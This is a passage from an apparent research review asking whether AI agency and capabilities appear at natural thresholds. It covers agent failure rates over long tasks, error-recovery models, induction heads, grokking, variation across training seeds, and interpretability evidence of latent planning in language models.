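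A running sum is far simpler than the work people give to agents, so Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker because they could not separate the effect of earlier errors from that of bad plans or missing knowledge.

### Does the risk of failure fall as a task proceeds?

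Real tasks do not divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured their length by the time a person would need. The data came from METR, a research organisation that estimates each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing at the next moment given success so far, is the same in every minute of that human time.

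If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, with a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It achieves 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% only on tasks about one-seventieth as long. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. Ord's model predicts 19 minutes for 80%, which is within the margin of error.

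The mathematics is the same as in the horizon formula, with minutes instead of steps. Halving the hazard rate doubles the time horizon at every success rate, and no particular hazard rate marks a boundary. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from their mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than they would under a constant hazard rate, perhaps because people are better at correcting errors.

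In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the claim of a constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, usually near 0.6, while humans had about 0.37. With k = 0.6, an agent completes 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% if the hazard rate were constant. But its 99% horizon is less than one-thousandth of its 50% horizon, compared with one-seventieth at a constant rate. Ord also noted that k hardly changed as models improved, and that nearly all the progress came from λ, which scales the hazard rate by the same factor throughout the task. If k measured how well agents recover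 from trouble, its stability would be evidence against a transition to a new kind of agent.

Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) showed that k cannot be interpreted this way, because a time-horizon curve compares different tasks, not different moments within one task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Going from very short tasks to one-hour tasks lowers the success rate by 29%, but going from eight-hour to nine-hour tasks lowers it by only about 9%, because by then almost all the successes come from easy tasks. The risk of failure seems to fall with time even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

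Zhao proved that the problem is general. If tasks differ in difficulty independently of their length, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within individual tasks. The true hazard rate could be falling, constant or rising, and measuring the curve more precisely would not show which.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard rate changes as a task proceeds. If the rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task, since both involve two hours of the same risk. If the rate rises, the agent is less likely to succeed at the two-hour task. When Zhao applied this idea to METR's records, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the rate appeared to rise. This result was less consistent in the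 newer release, and it disappeared there when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

Even if the estimated risk of failure rises during a task, there are two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they work, or longer tasks may be harder per minute. Zhao has to assume that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues, and has no way to test this with METR's data. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict and attributed this to correlated errors, but harder long tasks could produce the same pattern. Experiments like Sinha and colleagues', which vary the length of a single task, avoid this ambiguity.

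### Error correction as a possible transition

In all these models of failure, a small improvement gives a somewhat longer horizon. Error correction could produce a real transition. As an illustration, suppose that an agent on a long project introduces errors at random at an average rate of a per step. Whenever any errors remain, it repairs them one at a time at an average rate of b per step. The unrepaired errors form a queue, like customers at a counter, and a standard result about queues gives its average length:

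- if b exceeds a, the backlog settles at a/(b − a);
- otherwise it grows without limit.

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the agent has one unrepaired error on average, however long the project lasts. If a rises to 0.09, the average is nine. If a rises to 0.11, unrepaired errors keep accumulating and eventually overwhelm the work. A small improvement in either rate could therefore turn an agent that always fails on long enough projects into one that can continue indefinitely. The point where a equals b doesn't depend on a pass mark or the length of the task, so it is a much better candidate for a natural threshold than any value of p.

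But the transition is sharp only for projects that never end. If two agents start with no errors and repair them at a rate of 0.10, but one has a = 0.099 and the other has a = 0.101, both will have a backlog of about ten or eleven errors after 1,000 steps. The backlogs diverge clearly only much later, when the first levels off near 99 and the second keeps growing. A regulator who tested agents on tasks of ordinary length would see a gradual transition.

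The illustration also leaves out irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, include them in a model with three states, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of recovering, about 60% survive. Once some errors are irreversible, the critical point disappears, and survival rises gradually with the recovery rate but still tends to zero as tasks get longer.

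### How well agents recover

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. They identified 1,403 errors. The agents repaired 725 of these without help, typically within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. That is a large gain, but we cannot tell from two models whether it came gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might also have repaired some of its remaining errors in longer runs, so we cannot tell from its repair rate whether b exceeds a.

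Agents gained little from repairing only some of their errors. Among runs with at least one error, agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired only some, and 21% when they repaired none. A steady rise in the repair rate could therefore produce a much steeper rise in completed tasks, for the same reason as in the p^H formula.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found less recovery in 2,518 runs across software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of cases. In software engineering, 3% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40% after a wrong one. Errors do seem to lead to more errors outside the laboratory, though Wang and colleagues caution that hard tasks cause many errors anyway, which would explain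 part of such associations.

Recovery also varied greatly with the setting. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software-engineering cases but only 19% of computer-use cases, which mostly involved work in a command-line terminal. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test reveals an error the agent missed. If they are right, the same agent could be above the critical point where feedback is good and below it elsewhere. The threshold would then depend on the environment as well as the agent, so it could not be used directly in a rule about models.

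Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in most of these runs no agent acted on that evidence. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. These figures show how recovery fails, but not how often, because the sample excludes every run that an agent saved from failure.

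*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) makes a more direct claim of a transition. In three controlled environments, agents shifted sharply from reliable work to collapse as the task required them to track more information or more dependencies between its parts. The paper uses "phase transition" as a practical description, not in the strict physical sense. Its critical point is a level of task difficulty that differs from model to model. A better model can handle more before it collapses, but this does not identify a level of capability at which models become agents.

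None of these studies estimated a and b across a family of models, so there is no good evidence yet that any agent has crossed from a growing backlog to a stable one. A crossing should make time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The blog post *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that many people expect this because they think the planning and error-correction skills needed for a project of several weeks should also be enough for one of several months. A reader objected that a junior programmer who can finish a few weeks' work cannot necessarily lead a project lasting years. If longer projects demand new skills, better error correction alone will not remove the limit on how long a task agents can complete.

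However, engineers can build a model into a system that does have a true threshold. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For every move, their system made a separate request to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and supplied the strategy and the current position. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

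If there is only one wrong answer to compete with, and the samples are independent, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Increasing k brings this probability arbitrarily close to 1 if p is above 0.5, but lowers it if p is below 0.5. This threshold is exact and does not depend on the length of the task, since a longer task only requires a somewhat larger k. But small models were already far above the threshold on this puzzle, so it would not separate the most capable agents from the rest. Whether a model is above it on another task depends on how finely that task can be divided into steps and whether the model's errors are independent enough for voting to remove them.

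## Jumps within a training run and between repeated runs

An agent can become able to finish much longer tasks without any sudden change in its underlying model. But some changes in models are sudden, and the clearest examples occur within single training runs. Researchers study them mostly in small networks, because they can save many copies of a small network as it trains, examine its weights, and repeat the run with a different seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so different seeds produce different models.

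### Induction heads

Transformers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced the early jump in models' use of context to induction heads, which copy earlier patterns. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely next word. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it. The induction head then finds the token marked with "Mrs" and raises its probability.

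Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gained from context by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. The gap was under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) before the sudden improvement and about 0.4 nats after it, and it stayed near that level for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Loss is a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced this jump. The change also left a bump in the overall loss curve.

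One experiment tested whether induction heads cause the improvement by altering the network so that a single layer could form them, which normally takes two. With this change, one-layer models learned to make much more use of context than they otherwise did, and deeper models learned to use it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit from context. For large models, the evidence is correlational and comes from only about 15 copies of each model saved during training.

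The place of this jump is surprisingly regular. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training updates U before induction heads form is roughly

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of passages per update, C is the number of tokens per passage, and T is a constant. Doubling B therefore brings the heads after about 23% fewer updates, and doubling C after about 35% fewer. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and three seeds gave closely similar results. With passages of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads never formed.

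The random seed slightly changes when the jump occurs. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings, and the ability to copy appeared after anywhere from 5,650 to 7,400 updates. The supporting head, which marks each token with the one before it, formed first in every run, typically 975 updates before the jump. Small early gains in copying did not predict the jump's timing. But the supporting head alone is not a reliable sign that copying will follow. In an artificial language where the head was useful for other reasons, it also formed in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning to copy.

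The formation of induction heads comes closest to a natural boundary of all the jumps in this literature, because the mechanism is known, it forms at a reproducible point in training, and the change shows up in a continuous metric. However, large models pass this boundary in the first 1 or 2% of training, so it can't distinguish one finished model from another.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, gets new examples right. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside the network in one case in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

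One network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers as one adds hours on a clock. It represents each number as an angle and combines the angles of a and b with standard trigonometric identities. For every candidate answer c, it then computes

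cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113 for a whole number k

This value is highest when c is the right answer, but it is almost as high for some wrong answers. The network therefore adds up five such waves with different values of k, which peak together only at the right answer. Deleting these five frequencies from the network's output reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the others improved performance slightly.

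With the method known, they could look for it in earlier copies of the network. One measure, restricted loss, keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it falls as the general method improves. The other, excluded loss, removes those five frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs. It rises as the network relies less on memorised answers. The two measures divide training into three periods:

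| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises the training pairs and makes no use of the five frequencies | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The general method grows and gradually takes over from memory | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The remaining memorised answers disappear | Jumps to nearly 100% |

Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, drives the change from memorisation to the general method, because the general method works with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never grokked. With enough training data, performance on old and new pairs improved together, without a delay.

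Loss on new pairs also fell suddenly, so this jump too appears on a continuous metric. But the method behind it took about 8,000 passes to form, and the network didn't go from lacking the method to having it at any particular pass. At pass 9,000 the method was almost complete, but a test of only the network's answers would have shown little sign of it. The continuity argument therefore also applies within a single network. Windows on Theory describes the same pattern in networks that learn to tell whether a group of bits contains an odd number of ones. Their error drops abruptly, while the weights on the relevant bits grow gradually.

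These internal measures have a serious limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come. Nobody has reverse-engineered long-term planning in this way, so a regulator could not yet use such a measure to watch for such planning.

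Some evidence suggests that similar delays occur in ordinary language models. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports delayed generalisation on five points of English grammar in models with 35 to 130 million parameters. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found an internal change about 49,000 updates (about a third of the training run) before a difficult ability appeared in the model's behaviour. It found no such early change for seven easier benchmarks.

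### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

If networks learn some skills abruptly, it may seem odd that their overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation. They assumed that knowledge comes in separate units, or quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). After a network has learned the first n quanta, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all the others, and adding up their shares gives approximately

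L(n) = L∞ + c × n^−α

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of learning can remove and c is a constant. This is the familiar power law, even though each quantum arrives all at once.

Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen when they trained small networks on a mixture of 500 subtasks, with α set at 0.4. The most common subtask made up about a third of the examples, and the 100th most common only about 0.05%. On each subtask, loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and most were too small to show up in the average loss, which fell smoothly.

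Real language models fit the theory less neatly. In the Pythia models, a family with publicly available copies from throughout training, loss on some tokens fell at one particular model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, but they admit that smooth underlying learning might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law from the structure of the data and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the quantization model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with further training.

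A smooth loss curve therefore can't rule out sudden changes in agency. On the quantization model, an ability rises sharply if it depends on a single quantum or on several that networks learn at about the same time, and gradually if its quanta are far apart in the order of learning. Planning, tool use and persistent goal pursuit presumably draw on many skills, so they are more likely to improve gradually. Tasks that need all of their skills at once are an exception, because a model can't succeed at them until it has learned the last skill.

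Michaud and colleagues had only one run at each model size, and they noted that some of the apparent jumps might be noise. Testing this requires many runs at the same size.

### The same training with hundreds of seeds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from 250 seeds at every size on a counting task and from 200 seeds on an addition task. They varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, it trains on numbers of up to 35 digits and is tested on 40. Both tests measure whether a model has learned a general procedure or only one that works at the lengths it has seen.

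Researchers first drew scaling curves in the usual way, with one model at each size and the same seed throughout. On the counting task, the curve jumped dramatically with seed 93 but rose steadily with seed 205, although the data and settings were identical.

At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of models that failed on the longer problems and another that mostly solved them. A curve across sizes jumps when one model comes from the lower cluster and the next from the upper one, and it looks smooth when neighbouring models come from the same cluster. Using the same seed at every size doesn't change this, because the starting weights it produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another.

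For example, suppose that 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next size up. A laboratory that trains one model at each size has a 36% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a breakthrough. It has a 48% chance of seeing no change, and a 16% chance of seeing the larger model fail where the smaller one succeeded. All three results can come from the same 20-point rise in the success rate.

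The addition results followed this pattern, with the most common score jumping from low to high at a certain size while the average score rose more gradually. Among runs with more than 20% accuracy, the average score also rose gradually. The share of runs above 20% did too, except for one sudden jump between two and three layers.

Because exact-match accuracy can create jumps by itself, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous metric. They took the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged these values over all the answers. They chose the highest loss because errors are rare, and an average over all the tokens would hide them. The two clusters remained. This metric still focuses on the weakest point of each answer, much as exact match does, but it has no pass/fail cutoff, so models that differed only by small degrees should have filled the space between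 the clusters. On the counting task, the lower cluster was more spread out, and the case for two distinct groups is weaker.

### Minimum capacity

The distribution itself changed suddenly at one point. On the addition task, the smallest networks all failed. Once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some runs clearly succeeded while others still clearly failed. Zhao and colleagues interpret this point as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task at all. Networks had to be considerably larger before most runs succeeded. On the counting task, single-layer networks of every width failed on sequences longer than those they had trained on, though they were almost perfect at the trained lengths.

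Minimum capacity is a better candidate for a natural threshold than the size at which a particular curve jumps, because below it training fails with every seed. But reaching it only makes an ability possible, so a legal line drawn there would cover many models that lack the ability. A line at the size where most runs succeed would miss the smaller models that have it. Minimum capacity also differs between tasks. And since layers come in whole numbers, we can't test intermediate depths to see how abrupt the change is.

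Estimating minimum capacity from ordinary models is difficult too. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a task made an ability appear in smaller models than those that had shown it without fine-tuning. This suggests that the smaller models had the capacity but had seen too few relevant examples.

Increasing scale does not always make a run more likely to succeed. On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as networks became wider. Among the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, the average rose throughout, so the dip came from a fall in the probability of success.

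### Repeating the experiment with language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They did this with 80 different reinitialisations.

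When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not produce valid answers. At 10%, their scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The larger model's scores formed two clusters at a lower percentage of MMLU questions, and at 10% it consistently scored around 25% or higher.

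The clusters persisted when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). Losses on the general training text, however, formed one smooth peak across the 80 runs. Two models can therefore have similar training loss but differ in whether they can do a particular task.

This experiment is a limited imitation of pretraining. Qwen2.5 could already answer multiple-choice questions before the researchers damaged it, and much of the difference between the clusters was in the ability to answer in the right format, which is very different from learning to plan.

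In a further experiment, transformers trained from scratch learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler rule that moves the first auxiliary. On sentences where the rules differ, three-layer models formed a single cluster at around 70% accuracy. Six-layer models were more consistent. Most seeds gave 100%, but a few gave 0% because the models consistently followed the wrong rule. This experiment also shows that the probability of success can change sharply, which is an exception to the gradual pattern. When the share of sentences that favour the correct rule reached 10%, average accuracy across the seeds jumped from near zero to about 80%.

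A jump can therefore be real in each model even though where it occurs is a matter of chance. Finished models did fall into two groups with few in between, which is the kind of gap that the case for a natural threshold needs. But the gap was in measured ability, and models of the same size, trained on the same data, lay on both sides of it. A threshold in size or training computation could give only the odds that a model has the ability, and someone would have to test the model to find out whether it does.

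### Whether the pattern extends to larger models and agents

The strongest follow-up so far is by Baherwani and colleagues, who used ordinary Pythia models instead of partly rebuilt ones. They studied five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. On a task that required repeating a string, some seeds of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten seeds succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

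They then took a copy of a model from just before its jump and replaced the attention patterns in at most 16 heads with those from the next saved copy. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the other components the model needed were already largely in place. In small networks trained on artificial tasks, they removed the jump by pushing attention toward the right pattern from the start of training, which made loss fall quickly without a long plateau. Whether there is a jump therefore depends on the path training takes, just as water can turn to steam with or without a jump depending on how its temperature and pressure change.

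Baherwani and colleagues' results also make it harder to identify a single moment when a model acquires an ability. Each jump occurred on a single test example, and different examples of the same task jumped at different times in the same model, so a benchmark average would partly blur the jumps. They caution that all their models have fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks are elementary.

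Evidence on agents is thinner and mixed. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models on simulated household tasks and, in one recipe, also trained them to predict what they would observe next. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three seeds collapsed and never recovered, while the third gave the best result of any run that used this prediction signal. The seeds split between success and failure on an agentic task because training was unstable, not because only some runs acquired a new ability. Collapse can also be consistent across seeds. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), which studied reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter model, three seeds collapsed at exactly the same point at each learning rate where a collapse occurred.

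Other repeated runs show no split. *DAGent* (2026) used three seeds to train research agents built on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the standard deviation of its main results stayed below 1.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on programming problems, found a spread of about 0.7 to 1 point across three seeds at 7 billion parameters and less than 0.5 at 32 billion.

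Three seeds are too few to show whether outcomes split into two clusters. If one run in five failed, all three runs would still succeed about half the time. Models this capable may also be too large for outcomes to split, as the larger Qwen2.5 model was with the 10% mixture. Testing for two clusters in agentic capability would take dozens of runs at sizes where agents are only beginning to succeed, and none of these agent studies did that.

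## Planning: what is found inside models of different sizes

A language model can write out a plan before it acts, as reasoning models do, in words anyone can read. It can also select something to write later while still producing earlier words, with no sign of this in the text. Researchers call this latent planning, and they can confirm it only by examining the network's internal activity. If latent planning appeared suddenly, that would be better evidence of a natural threshold than a jump in a test score.

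### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also shapes the intervening words so that the later word fits.

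The paper's example of forward planning on its own is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation probably didn't affect that word.

Many earlier studies did not establish even the first condition. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activity, and treated its success at predicting later text as evidence of planning. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. Hanna and Ameisen had models continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and in some models a probe could often predict the animal before the sentence began. They then replaced the activity at that point with activity from a story that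 led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's main test uses the English articles "a" and "an". A model is given the start of a sentence, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and the expected continuation is "an accountant". The model writes one token at a time, so it has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The test has 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, and 105 of them need "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately.

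A companion test uses verbs. If there were five dogs and four left, the model should continue "Now there" with "is", because the answer is one dog. They ran both tests on five models from the Qwen-3 family:

| Parameters | Writes "an" where needed | Writes "is" where needed | Features for the planned word, where "an" is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Fails | Very few |
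| 4 billion | Sometimes | Just under half the time | Many when it succeeds, fewer when it fails |
| 8 billion | More often | Always | Many when it succeeds, fewer when it fails |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Always | Many in both cases |

The small models failed even though they could do the arithmetic. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, even the smallest model gave the right number. Without a supplied verb, the weaker models wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

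The last column of the table comes from transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate a layer's activity into a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally stands for one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the model produced the article. It activated other features that made "an" the more likely next word.

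To test whether these features cause the choice, Hanna and Ameisen switched them off where a model had succeeded, and its probability of writing "an" fell. Where a model had failed, they multiplied the features' activity by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but boosting random features did not help. The middle-sized models therefore already had a working version of the mechanism, but often failed to activate it strongly enough.

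The model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would involve no planning, but this explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the same pattern appeared. Most of the "accountant" feature's influence on "an" also passes through an intermediate step, rather than coming directly from how often the two words occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen froze the features in between, boosting the "accountant" feature had much less effect.

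These results are the clearest case of a threshold in behaviour above a more gradual change in mechanism. Because "a" is far more common than "an", the planning features have to overcome a habit. As an illustration, let s be the strength with which they favour "an" and b the strength of the habit of writing "a". Of the probability that the model gives to the two articles together, the share that goes to "an" is

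1 / (1 + e^(−(s − b)))

With b = 2, raising s from 1.5 to 2.5 raises this share from 38% to 62%. But a model that always writes the more probable article switches from always "a" to always "an" over the same range, a jump similar to the one a pass mark produces on a multiple-choice question. Success with the articles rose gradually, probably because the habit is stronger for some sentences than for others. A program generated the verb sentences from a single template, which may be why success on them rose from just under half at 4 billion parameters to 100% at 8 billion.

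The switch does not depend on scale alone. Among base models, which have had no instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), most sizes did slightly better with "an", but none learned to use "is" reliably. In Spanish, where the choice was between "el" and "la", no model got "la" right more than 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning piecemeal, learning it first where it most reduces their training loss. They had only one model at each size, so they could not tell how much the switching point would vary between seeds.

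### Planning across a line of verse

The shortest possible planning is from an article to the noun that follows it. A rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead, because a writer who knows the last word of the second line can prepare for it from the start of that line.

Hanna and Ameisen gave the five Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines to complete. The largest model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, but it did little planning for the rhyme when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching end of a line caused it to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

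The researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which showed forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, then had the model supply a new last word while they kept steering it toward the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to produce that rhyme after the altered line than after the original, so it had not chosen the earlier words of the altered line to lead up to the rhyme. In rare cases, the largest model did plan for a short phrase such as "in the night".

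Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had reported longer-range planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the planned word had shaped the line's construction as well as its ending. Haiku met both conditions over a full line, which Qwen-3 rarely did. But Haiku differs from the Qwen models in training as well as size, so the contrast does not show that scale produced the ability.

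Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that this evidence consists of a few examples from one proprietary model. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they computed the average difference in a model's activity between opening lines ending in one sound and those ending in the other. Adding this difference at the end of a new opening line usually changed the rhyme of the second line. When they removed the first line and the last word of the second, models still supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance. This held even at 1 billion parameters, and the effect generally grew with size and instruction tuning.

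Maar and colleagues found backward planning in verse at 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen found little at 14 billion. This may be partly because Hanna and Ameisen's search missed many rhyme features, as they acknowledge, which would have weakened their steering. Their criterion was also stricter. They required a steered line to fit the new rhyme better than the original line does, whereas Maar and colleagues asked only whether the line makes its rhyme likelier than chance. If planning increases gradually with model size, a lenient test would detect it in smaller models than a strict test would, so the apparent threshold would depend on the test.

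Models also differ in where they store the plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to read the coming rhyme word from activity at the line break. In the Gemma-3 family, the probes did better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, by 0.11 at 1 billion parameters and 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest models showed a clear advantage at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did. Those two models kept attending to the rhyme word in the first line, although information about the rhyme was also available at the line break.

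Gemma-3-27B is the only model they tested that used the line break in this way. This apparent discontinuity in mechanism does not match a threshold in size, because the Llama model is more than twice as large and does not use the line break this way. Maar and colleagues also found that they could steer Gemma 2, an older model with only 9 billion parameters, at the line break. The difference seems to come from the design or training of the Gemma models. It also matters little for behaviour, because a model that looks back at the first line whenever it needs the rhyme can still write the couplet.

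### Planning learned by reinforcement learning

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan backward. If a model in pretraining wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", and the model then predicts "accountant" as if it had predicted correctly. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which should put more pressure on it to plan.

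In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error. Its designers gave it no planning procedure and no model of how the game works. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so good play depends on looking ahead.

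Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn on the grid, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. When a route turned out to be blocked, the agent replaced it with a longer one.

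The routes also controlled what the agent did. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the agent's internal activity so that it represented the long route as its plan. When they altered the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random alterations of similar strength, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

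They also followed the plans through training, using copies of the agent saved every million moves for the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves. The internal plans gained most of their accuracy near the start and improved slightly after that. To measure planning in behaviour, they made the agent stand still for five turns before it moved and counted how many extra levels it solved. The extra time helped reliably only once the internal plans were reasonably accurate. This resembles grokking, but the two changes in the Sokoban agent came close together, and copies saved a million moves apart can't show whether either change was abrupt. The result comes from a single training run.

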